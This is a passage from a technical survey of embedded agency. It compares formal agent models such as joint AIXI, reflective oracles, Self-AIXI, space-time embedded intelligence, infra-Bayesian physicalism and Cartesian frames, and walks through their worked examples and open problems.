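The agent's hardware can also be raw material for its goal. A diamond maximiser, for example, could use the carbon in its own circuit boards to make diamond. It should keep the boards until it has nothing left to make or protect, and then convert them if it can. To get this order right, it has to count the carbon in its boards like any other carbon, and also understand that the boards carry out its plans.

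A bridge hypothesis uses the ontology of the agent's current model, so an ontological crisis can break it too. If Cai describes its sensor as a group of tiles and then adopts a model without tiles, it has to identify both its sensor and whatever it was trying to maximise again in the new model.

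## Can the standard formal agent be made to model itself?

AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses because it is harder to compute than any of them. Each environment in its class is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate its probabilities with estimates that only rise towards the true values. The weighted average of these environments is also lower semicomputable, so the universal predictor belongs to its own class. But AIXI must also choose between actions by comparing their values, and an estimate that has been lower for a billion steps may still rise past the other. No lower semicomputable procedure can make this comparison reliably, so a world that contains AIXI lies outside the class.

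Adding AIXI to the class doesn't help, because it changes the agent's beliefs and therefore which agent is best, and the new best agent is again missing from the class. The designers need a class that contains the agents that are best given beliefs about that class. Game theorists call finding such a class the grain of truth problem, because each agent's prior must give some weight to the truth about the others.

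Small solutions are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play it repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the two players' beliefs are consistent. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this class covers only one known game. A universe-optimising agent needs a class that includes every computable world.

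### Joint AIXI

The most direct repair treats the agent's actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter define an agent of this kind, joint AIXI, and prove what they can about it. Ordinary AIXI feeds its actions into each environment program. Joint AIXI uses programs that print the whole history, actions and percepts alternately, so the same rules can explain both. If ξ is the universal distribution over such histories, the probability of percept e after history h and action a is

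ξ(e | h, a) = ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h, a).

Joint AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to these probabilities.

Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs are equally likely. In the first, the agent presses a button 90 per cent of the time and a hidden lamp is on. In the second, it presses the button 10 per cent of the time and the lamp is off. When ordinary AIXI presses the button, its probability that the lamp is on stays at 50 per cent, since only percepts change its weights. Joint AIXI raises the probability to 90 per cent. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would expect on learning that it had taken it, whereas in causal decision theory it counts only what the action causes.

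Wyeth and Hutter consider an extremely simple environment in which each percept is a single bit of reward that copies the agent's last action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of true percepts tends to zero, so its total prediction loss grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's total loss is limited, because its prior gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight, and the probability it assigns to the true percepts can never fall below that weight.

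The proof comes from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, who studied sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. Any child would notice the pattern. The universal predictor may never become fully confident of it, because some programs print a few bits and then fall silent, so the predictor always keeps some probability for the sequence ending. An adversary can exploit this as follows:

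1. The adversary picks a number n and watches the predictor's rising estimates. As soon as the string so far, extended by some next bit, gets a weight above 2^−n, the adversary writes the opposite bit and starts watching again.
2. Every such move throws away at least 2^−n of weight, so it can happen at most 2^n times. After the last one, the two possible continuations together have a weight of at most 2 × 2^−n.
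3. The string itself is easy to describe, since anyone who knows n can run the same procedure. Its weight is therefore at least about 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for n.
4. The predictor's probability that the string continues is then at most about 2^(1 − n + K(n)).

For n = 100, about 13 bits are enough to encode n, so this probability is around 2^−86, ignoring constant factors. The predictor assigns almost all its probability to the sequence being over, and the adversary then continues it with another string of the same kind. To turn the result into a history, the adversary writes every bit twice, first as an action and then as a percept that copies it. Programs that stop after a given bit of the original become programs that stop between the two copies. The predictor therefore repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to the percept not arriving. The probability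 of the whole run is the product of the probabilities that each percept does arrive, so it goes to zero.

The failure is milder than it sounds. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of each correct bit stays above some positive constant. The rest of the probability goes to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong bit.

One remedy is to normalise the predictions by dividing the probability of each possible next bit by the total for both bits. If the right bit has probability 0.3, the wrong one 0.01 and the end of the sequence 0.69, the normalised probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.03. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the agent takes, in the sense that its probability for the next true percept tends to 1.

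If a program prints a wrong percept, one can detect the first such percept and stop the program there, because the environment is deterministic and computable. The result is a program for one finite string, and it has to encode where that string ends. Programs that print the string as the start of a longer output do not need to encode this, and as the history grows they gain almost all the weight. The wrong percept's share of the weight therefore tends to zero.

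This guarantee is weaker than AIXI's. Nobody has proved how fast the agent learns, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments involving chance, though the question is open. The negative result is also limited, because it applies only when an adversary picks the actions. The adversary's sequence of actions must be uncomputable, or the whole history would be computable and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee good predictions. For example, an agent that always chose 1 in the copying environment would soon predict its percepts well. Joint AIXI's own choices come from a process outside its hypotheses, so Solomonoff's theorem doesn't cover them, but nothing suggests that it would act like the adversary. Nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

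### Reflective oracles

Another repair is to enlarge the class until it includes the agent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an idealised device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

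This last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to print 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No fixed answer can be right. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were 0.3, the machine would print 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. If q were 0.8, the machine would print 1 with probability 0.2, so the oracle would have to answer no every time. Only q = 0.5 is consistent, because the machine then prints 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may randomise.

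Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently. By varying p, a program can find another program's probabilities as precisely as it likes. Ten questions narrow a probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. The program doesn't have to run the other one, so the two avoid an endless loop of simulating each other.

With such an oracle, an agent can be an ordinary part of the program that describes its world. In one of their examples, the world program runs the agent's program and returns $20 if the agent chooses action 0 and $15 if it chooses action 1. Let the utilities of these outcomes be 1 and 0.75. The agent imagines a coin that comes up heads with probability

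(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375,

and asks the oracle whether heads is more likely than not. The answer is no, so it takes action 0 and gets $20. If the two actions were equally good, the coin would be fair and the oracle could pick either.

The same construction works when the world contains other agents. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two players' coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose choice is predictable loses. If both players decide by consulting the oracle, its answers make each of them choose heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

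The agent in this model has a utility function over what the world program returns, and needs no reward signal. But its designers have to supply a second function that gives the result of each action, including those the agent doesn't take. With this function, the agent can easily choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, because it already has the result of taking each one.

### Reflective AIXI

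In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended the idea to reflective AIXI, an agent that learns and acts over many steps. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with access to the oracle can compute. It chooses between actions by querying the oracle about which has the higher expected reward. Comparing actions put the original AIXI outside its own set of hypotheses, but any of reflective AIXI's hypotheses can make the same comparison by querying the same oracle. Reflective AIXI is therefore a machine of the same kind as its hypotheses, and its prior gives positive weight to worlds that contain machines like it.

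Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary randomised program can get arbitrarily close to reflective AIXI if it runs for long enough. The same has been proved for standard AIXI only if it accepts a margin of error in its choices. Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective-oracle approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

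Wyeth and colleagues repair some gaps in the 2016 proof and give a full solution to the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Players who know the rules of a repeated game and learn about each other end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Players who at first know neither the game nor that other players exist also come close if they explore by Thompson sampling.

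All this depends on every agent consulting the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical and find hard to defend for real agents. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If one driver's oracle has both keep left and the other's has both keep right, the drivers could mispredict each other and collide. A shared oracle therefore gives the agents a convention that real agents would have to establish some other way.

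Reflective AIXI can model a copy of itself elsewhere in its environment, but the environment still takes the agent's own actions as inputs from outside. Even if a hypothesis includes the computer that runs the agent, nothing in the definition identifies that computer's output with the action the agent is about to choose.

### Self-AIXI

An agent could also learn about itself by watching what it does. Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps one weighted mixture of environments and another, ζ, of policies it might be following, and updates ζ after each of its own actions. At every step it takes the action a that maximises

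Q(h, a) = the expected reward if it takes a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts.

Self-AIXI chooses each action by improving a little on the behaviour that ζ predicts, rather than by searching through plans. Since ζ learns from the agent's past choices, it comes to predict these improvements. Under certain conditions the agent's behaviour converges to AIXI's. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people may plan in much the same way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

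Self-AIXI should handle some changes to itself better than AIXI does. For example, AIXI values the pill that makes its next ten choices random at 11 and refusing it at 10, because it assumes that it will go on choosing well. A Self-AIXI that has seen itself choose at random after small doses can expect the same after a full dose, so it values the pill at only 6 and refuses it. It also correctly attributes the bad choices to a change in its own policy, rather than to something in the world scrambling its actions.

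The original convergence proof assumed that the mixture ζ includes the policy Self-AIXI actually follows, but did not construct such a mixture. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently showed that reflective oracles provide one. The proof also required the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that nobody had verified for any choice of mixtures. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes this condition and proves that a Self-AIXI which sometimes acts at random eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best achievable value. But if the agent acts at random on 1 per cent of steps and one of its two actions is fatal, it will take the fatal one after about 200 steps on average, even if it predicts the danger.

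Kim and Lee also introduce an agent that has no model of its environment. For each action, it predicts the total reward over a fixed number of coming steps from what followed similar choices in the past, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Since those rewards depend on what it will do later, it too has to predict itself, and a reflective oracle again makes this consistent. An agent can therefore predict itself without a model of its environment when its goal is reward. This does not help with building a diamond maximiser, because an agent without such a model has nothing that could represent diamond.

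Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent and its environment as independent, so the agent can infer nothing about the world from what it learns about its own policy, even if the world is full of machines that run the same program.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this independence. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", a probability distribution λ over complete histories of actions and percepts. The probability λ(a | h) describes the agent, and λ(e | h, a) describes everything else. The agent combines all universes into a mixture ρ that favours simple ones, and updates ρ on its actions as well as its percepts.

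So far this resembles joint AIXI, but here the class includes the universe the agent is in. The framework achieves this with either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can use to make their predictions. The paper proves that such a predictor exists. Because the agent's history then comes from one of its own hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth and there is no need to treat its actions as an adversary's.

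To act, the agent looks for an embedded best response, which is the policy π with the highest expected reward when π supplies the actions and ρ(e | h, a) supplies the percepts. The definition requires ρ to give every possible history a positive probability. This prevents the division by zero that arose for the agent choosing between five and ten dollars, because the agent is never certain that it will leave the ten. But the agent can still draw strange conclusions about unlikely actions. For example, an agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits could expect going right to end badly.

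The framework departs furthest from standard game theory in how it treats copies of the agent. Suppose an agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. The agent's expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and p + 3(1 − p) if it defects, so it cooperates if p is above 0.75. If p is close to 1, it expects about 2 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting.

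The agent has reason to expect a high p because worlds with similar agents are simpler. If two unrelated agents take 100 bits each to describe, a world with both needs 200 bits to describe them. A world with two copies of one agent might need 100 bits for the program and 10 more to say that it runs twice, which makes it 2^90 times as likely under the universal prior. The paper proves that with a prior of this kind, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

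It also proves that agents of this type, if their beliefs include the truth, come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including those about how the others' choices correlate with its own. These beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen after an action that nobody takes. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities needs further conditions.

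A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy, and that defecting earns 1 unit more whatever the copy does. The framework uses evidential reasoning mainly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible and fits today's predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities, but neither reason answers the objection. The dispute may matter less for a universe-optimising agent, because the dilemma arises only if each copy wants reward for itself. Two copies of a diamond maximiser count the same diamonds, so neither gains at the other's expense.

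Today's language models learn from whole transcripts of actions and responses, so they are joint predictors in a loose sense. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, warns that this doesn't by itself give them the guarantees of a universal model of the environment. He also shows that a small average error can become large once an agent plans with its predictor. Suppose that in training the predictor's average loss exceeds the ideal by only 0.0001 bits per run, and the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1,024. His bound on the total squared error over a run is

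2 ln 2 × (10 + κ × 0.0001 × 1,024),

where κ is the largest factor by which the planner visits any situation more often than the training policy did. With κ = 1 the bound is about 14, and with κ = 1,000 it is about 156. He proves that for infinitely many environments the error really can grow this way. A planner tends to make matters worse, since it heads for the situations about which its predictor is too optimistic. His model keeps the agent's policy separate from its predictions, so these errors come on top of any difficulty with self-prediction.

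### What the repaired agents can represent

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits the embedded framework with solving two problems, that AIXI can't consider itself part of its environment and that it can't consider other AIXIs there. The claim is fair for the second problem but overstates how far the framework solves the first. The entries below, which follow from the definitions, show this by comparing how each design would deal with the accidents and opportunities a physical agent faces.

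| Agent | Its own death | Side effects of its thinking | Changes to its code | A goal beyond reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | As missing probability, unless normalised | Predicts them but can't plan around them | Predicts them but ignores them in planning | No |
| Agent inside a world program | As an outcome | Only if the designers write them in | Not applicable, since it acts once | Yes |
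| Reflective AIXI | Only as endless empty percepts | No | Only in other agents | No |
| Self-AIXI with an oracle | Only as endless empty percepts | No | Yes, as changes in its policy | No |
| Embedded best response | Only as endless empty percepts | Predicts them but can't plan around them | Predicts them but ignores them in planning | No |

Repairing joint AIXI's learning can undo a way of representing the agent's death. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as the chance of dying, but the same missing probability spoils joint AIXI's learning, and normalisation restores the learning by removing it. A reflective oracle has a similar effect. Wyeth and colleagues explain that when a program stops producing output, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs, so the program appears to continue. The agent can still represent death as an endless run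 of empty percepts with no reward, provided rewards are never negative, but it has to learn when to expect this. Wyeth and Hutter found that treating the missing probability as ignorance and assuming the worst makes an agent's values easier to compute. They accept that this doesn't justify the pessimism, and suggest looking for a better-founded normalisation instead.

The entries on code are more surprising, because an agent with an accurate self-model can still take the pill if its planning rule overrides that model. An embedded agent's universes can predict that the pill will make its choices random. But the embedded best response replaces those predicted choices with the policy π, and assumes that the agent will carry π out. The agent therefore values the pill at 11 and takes it, as AIXI does. Joint AIXI makes the same mistake for the same reason. Self-AIXI avoids it because it looks only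 one step ahead and relies on its self-model for the rest.

Something similar happens in the Heating Up game, where the box destroys the prizes if the agent thinks too hard. A universe can include the agent's hardware, so it can predict that a long search for the winning action will heat the computer. The agent still can't decide to search less, because like AIXI it compares every policy before it acts. It would also see no value in a faster processor, because its definition already gives it unlimited computing power.

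Only the agent inside a world program has a goal that isn't defined in terms of percepts. The others maximise reward, and although Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous function of the history in place of reward, that function depends only on actions and percepts. A "universe" in the embedded framework is also a distribution over one agent's actions and percepts. It need not specify where the agent's sensors are or what its circuits are made of. Space-time embedded intelligence and infra-Bayesian physicalism are attempts to address this. The agent inside a world program could maximise diamond if every program it considered output the amount of diamond in a fixed format, but its designers would first have to identify the diamond in each program.

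## Can an agent and its goal be defined from within physics?

The repaired versions of AIXI still start with an agent that exchanges actions and percepts with a separate environment. One can instead start with the physical universe and treat the agent as one of the things the universe computes. The agent is then not guaranteed to have sensors, memory or actions, so a theory of it needs another way to specify where the agent is, what it could do and what its goal refers to.

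### The agent as bits on a tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) reaches such a theory in two steps. The first puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can read and change them, while an unlimited outside computer still runs the code. Even at this step, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

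They then remove the outside computer, so that the environment runs the agent as well. They picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like the rest of its working memory, and the agent gets only as much computation as the machine happens to give it. Designers choose only what is on the tape at the start. The best choice is

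π* = argmax V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits,

where the value of any sequence of tape contents is

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t × u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)], summed over all π_t.

Here π_t is what the tape holds at step t, and ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into π_t. The function u gives the utility at that step, and γ_t is the step's weight. The limit l is the number of bits programmers are willing to write. It applies only at the start, since the program can grow once the environment is running it.

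This formula gives the right answer in cases where AIXI and most of its repaired versions fail. For example, ρ can predict that the pill will make a program's later choices random, or that a brute-force search in the Heating Up game will overheat its computer, so such programs score lower. The formula does not assume that the agent will later carry out the best plan.

Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a pattern called the heart. It gets a utility of 1 at each step while the heart survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so a good starting square has to avoid them. The boundary between the square and its surroundings may soon disappear, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it started.

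After the first step, π_t can also stand for the whole environment. Orseau and Ring mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the entire grid. An agent with that goal optimises its whole universe, although that universe is very small.

### What the formula leaves to the designers

Suppose a bare heart survives 1,000 steps without gliders but only 10 with them, while a heart with a shield survives 800 without gliders and 600 with them. If ρ gives gliders a probability of 0.1, the bare heart survives 901 steps on average and the shielded one 780. If the probability is 0.5, the averages are 505 and 700. The best starting program therefore depends on ρ, which the designers have to supply.

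Soares objects that ρ already describes our beliefs about the environment, so the formula explains little about naturalised induction. In his view, it describes the problem people face when building an embedded agent. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal prior adjusted to include everything we know. This prior gives the designers a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't explain how the agent should learn once it is running.

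The formula also leaves the hardest thinking to the designers. If ρ includes the exact hash in the Heating Up game, the best starting program contains the answer and takes all ten prizes while staying cool. The work of finding that answer doesn't count, because it happens before the agent exists. Orseau and Ring accept something close to this when they write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

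Wyeth and Hutter say the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can tell us much about intelligence. For example, the formula doesn't imply that the best bits will predict, plan or remember anything. Vanessa Kosoy, who later worked on the same problem, says in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the approach had problems and didn't really take off.

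MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced follow-up work by Fallenstein and Soares on self-improving agents that treat their own future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In a model based on formal logic, they found that a naive approach can let an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It waits because it trusts tomorrow's version of itself to make sure the button gets pressed, and tomorrow's version reasons the same way.

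### Software and the machine that interprets it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the idea of an intelligent program repeats Descartes's mistake. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland, which turned mental events into physical ones. In Bennett's view, the computer that interprets a program plays the part of the gland. He writes the result of running software f₁ on an interpreter f₂ in a world f₃ as

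f₃(f₂(f₁)).

Success depends on the whole expression, so a claim about how well f₁ performs on its own has no objective meaning. He calls the mistake of making such claims computational dualism, and gives AIXI's dependence on its reference machine as an example.

Bennett's alternative starts with the possible states of the environment. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. An agent's body corresponds to a finite vocabulary of facts, such as all the facts about one particular computer. A task consists of some inputs and the outputs that count as correct, and a policy is a statement in the vocabulary that limits which outputs are possible. An agent should choose the weakest policy that fits the examples it has seen, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open. AIXI would instead favour the shortest. Bennett reports experiments in which weak policies generalised at 1.1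 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

The criticism of AIXI is fair, but the alternative also depends on the designers' choices. To prove that weakness is the best guide, Bennett assumes that every task in a vocabulary is equally likely. He defends this on the ground that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another, but a designer could reasonably expect some tasks to be more common than others. He also leaves open how to decide which outputs are correct. The designers of a diamond maximiser would have to decide in advance which statements describe more diamond, in a vocabulary that later physics might replace.

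### Beliefs as sets of distributions

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to build a theory in which the agent learns what kind of universe it is in. An embedded agent can't hold a complete description of a world bigger than itself, so they don't require it to have one. Each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set, and chooses the plan whose worst expected result is best.

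Suppose drilling into a rock yields 10 grams of diamond if the rock contains a seam and none otherwise, and the agent knows only that the probability of a seam is between 0.3 and 0.8. Recycling old tools yields 4 grams for certain. In the worst case, the expected yield from drilling is 0.3 × 10 = 3 grams, so an agent that compares worst cases recycles. An agent that averaged the range would use 0.55, expect 5.5 grams and drill.

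The cautious agent may miss good opportunities, but if the true distribution is in the set, its expected result is guaranteed to be at least as good as the worst case it calculated. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy contrasts this with an ordinary learner that watches a stream of bits. One of its hypotheses correctly describes the pattern in the even-numbered bits, but none fits the odd-numbered ones. This can stop the learner from ever settling on the right pattern for the even bits. A hypothesis that is a set of distributions can describe the even bits and leave the odd ones unspecified.

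### Hypotheses without a camera

AIXI's hypotheses have to predict percepts, so each one combines laws of physics with a bridge hypothesis. Kosoy thinks this undermines the argument for preferring simple hypotheses, because the laws may be simple but the rule that turns quantum fields into camera pixels is extremely complicated. Bridge hypotheses also allow some absurd ideas to be added with little extra complexity. For example, an agent might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, when the strength of electromagnetism changes, which someone could test by covering the camera with a towel.

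"Every pixel is black" might take 20 extra bits to describe in terms of percepts, so this hypothesis would keep about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Describing it in terms of particles would require describing the camera and picking out its sensor, which might take many thousands of bits and so leave the hypothesis with practically no weight. Kosoy and Appel want the agent to judge hypotheses in the second way. They also expect this to weaken the simulation objection, because a hostile simulator gains much of its advantage by offering the agent a simpler bridge.

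Their agent therefore considers hypotheses about physics together with hypotheses about what programs output. In their terms, a computational universe is a list of outputs, one for every program under consideration. Most such lists contain mistakes, and an agent that hasn't run a program doesn't know which lists give its output correctly. A physicalist hypothesis is a set of joint distributions over these lists and the possible states of the physical world. Different hypotheses can describe physical states in completely different ways.

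The bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, it tests whether one could change a program's listed output without contradicting anything in the physical world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If the physical world is compatible with either 63 or 42 as the answer, nobody has calculated it on a calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. If only 63 is compatible, the world is running that computation somewhere.

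This can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp is red with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such a case

highest probability that the program isn't running = 1 − d,

where d is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. Here d is 0.7, so this probability is 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, d would be 0 and the program might not be running at all.

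The calculation works only because the agent leaves the output open. Kosoy explains in a comment that if a single distribution replaced the set, then under the transform, more or less every program would count as always running.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, G. For any history h of actions and percepts, the computation G(h) gives its next action. To test a hypothesis, the agent uses the bridge transform to find which of these computations the universe runs. If the universe runs G on certain histories, the agent should expect the percepts in those histories. It can largely ignore a universe that never runs G. Nobody has to write a bridge hypothesis by hand, and a theory such as evolution can gain support by explaining why the agent exists.

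This framework can also represent the agent's destruction. If an anvil destroys the only computer that runs G, the universe continues but G has no later histories in it. Kosoy treats a change to the agent's program as a special case of destruction, since something different exists afterwards.

The agent compares policies by supposing that G's outputs agree with each one in turn and finding the worst expected loss, where lower is better. It supposes this only for histories in which the universe really ran every earlier step. Otherwise the supposition would also cover copies with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative.

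They also define a score for agents, similar to Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the agent. There is no obvious counterpart to AIXI, meaning an agent with the highest possible score. They expect an infinite version of the theory to allow agents with arbitrarily high scores.

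### A goal about computations

The agent can't state its goal in terms of physical states, because these differ from one hypothesis to the next. Kosoy and Appel reject the option of requiring every hypothesis to include a map from its own states to the terms of the goal, much as de Blanc's φ does. Such a map is another bridge, and it again gives strange hypotheses short descriptions. For example, a hypothesis in which physics changes when all paperclips are red would need few extra bits.

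The goal is defined in terms of computations. To build a diamond maximiser, the programmers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as a theory of atoms. They would then write programs that simulate how a world develops under that theory. A history counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate it. When the agent replaces its theory of atoms with a theory of quantum fields, its description of physical states changes but these programs don't. The bridge transform determines whether the fields carry out the same computations.

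A commenter asked how the framework could solve ontology identification when the physical states drop out of the calculation. Kosoy replied that it does so by taking computations as the correct ontology and providing ways to translate other ontologies into that one. An advantage is that all agents of this kind have goals over the same set of possibilities, so we can say exactly when two of them have the same goal.

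The approach may fail if the programmers' theory of atoms is slightly wrong. A world of quantum fields doesn't behave exactly like a world of classical atoms, so it may not run the programs that simulate classical atoms, even where it contains diamond. Like AIXI-atomic, the agent would then find no diamond. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the computations relevant to physics may not include the ones relevant to diamond, and they leave open what to do if the chosen theory involves chance. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to quantum theory, but describes it as "still somewhat tentative".

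The definition also doesn't distinguish a physical process from an accurate simulation of it. If a computer runs the programmers' simulation of a world full of diamond, the universe is running those computations, so the diamond counts. A diamond maximiser built this way could therefore build such a computer instead of making any diamond. For AIXI-atomic, simulated diamond was worth nothing. Treating simulations as real may be right for a goal about happy people, if a simulated person can be happy, but it isn't what Arbital's programmers wanted.

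### The monotonicity condition

The original theory restricts which goals an agent can have. The bridge transform can establish that a computation is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal more. Suppose an agent wants to prevent a certain computation, such as the simulation of a person in pain. It can't rule out that this is already happening somewhere too small to notice, and it evaluates every plan by the worst case. It therefore expects the same harm whatever it does, so the goal has no effect on its choices.

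The agent can only pursue goals for which extra computations never make things worse, a restriction Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. In a comment, Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that could experience a red room, a green room, both or neither. If its loss is 6 with only the red room and 8 with only the green one, its loss must be at least 8 with neither and at most 6 with both. Under this principle, the agent can't prefer not existing to being in a green room.

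For such an agent, death is always the worst outcome and an additional copy is never harmful. More generally, no world can be worse than nothing. This matters little for a diamond maximiser, since a universe without diamond is already its worst outcome. But it rules out an agent that wants as little glass as possible, and most people can imagine lives and worlds they consider worse than nothing.

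Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses in 2021. Human beings may not be perfect physicalists, or the formalism may be wrong. An agent might also rank death above the worst outcome because it isn't certain that death is the end. One could also accept the consequences. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents an amendment whose mathematics Kosoy devised. Roughly, the new version of the bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs no more computations than the hypothesis requires. The agent can now believe that a program isn't running, so it can have a reason to stop one from running. The amendment also lets an agent with several copies care about all of them, whereas the original definition counted only the copy that was best off.

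The drawback is that learning can make the agent consider something it had ruled out. In a world with one possible physical state and one program that outputs 1 or 2, an agent that knows nothing about the output concludes from the new transform that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, the same transform implies that the program is running. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel mentioned a fix of this kind and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has yet proved how well these agents learn with either version, and the 2025 post calls this the biggest hole in the theory.

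### The boundary as a choice

Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed another approach in 2020 called Cartesian frames. He keeps the division between agent and environment but treats it as one of many ways to describe the same world. A frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Each cell contains the world that results from that pair of options.

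Suppose a robot's program can either press a lump of carbon or wait, and its battery is either charged or flat.

| | Battery charged | Battery flat |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Diamond | No diamond, worn motor |
| Wait | No diamond, charge saved | No diamond, no charge |

An agent can ensure a result if at least one row leads to it in every column. Here the program can ensure that there is no diamond, by waiting. It can't ensure that there is diamond, because the battery may be flat.

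The table doesn't list percepts, but it still determines what the agent can observe. To observe whether the battery is charged, the agent would need a row for every policy that depends on the battery's state, such as "press if charged, otherwise wait". This table has no such row. It also follows that an agent can't both observe a fact and control it, because it could then choose to make the fact false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false, which is a contradiction.

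Now suppose the robot also has a charger, and we count its battery as part of the agent. The new agent has four options, one for each cell of the old table, and the environment has only one. This agent can ensure that there is diamond, even though we have changed only the boundary and not the set of possible worlds.

Frames therefore let us compare boundaries, but they don't determine which one to use. The second table makes sense only if something in the robot really decides whether to charge the battery. Someone also has to list the possible worlds before filling in the table, so a goal stated in terms of those worlds can still lose its meaning when the theory of physics changes.

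### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Where the agent is | How to compare its options | What the goal is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedding | In the bits that designers write at the start | Designers compare starting programs | The contents of the tape, or the whole environment |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Wherever the universe runs its code | Suppose that its code follows each policy | Which computations the universe runs |
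| Cartesian frames | Wherever the table puts it | Compare rows | Worlds on a fixed list |
| Bennett's alternative | In part of the environment, described by a vocabulary | Compare the outputs its policy allows | A given set of correct outputs |

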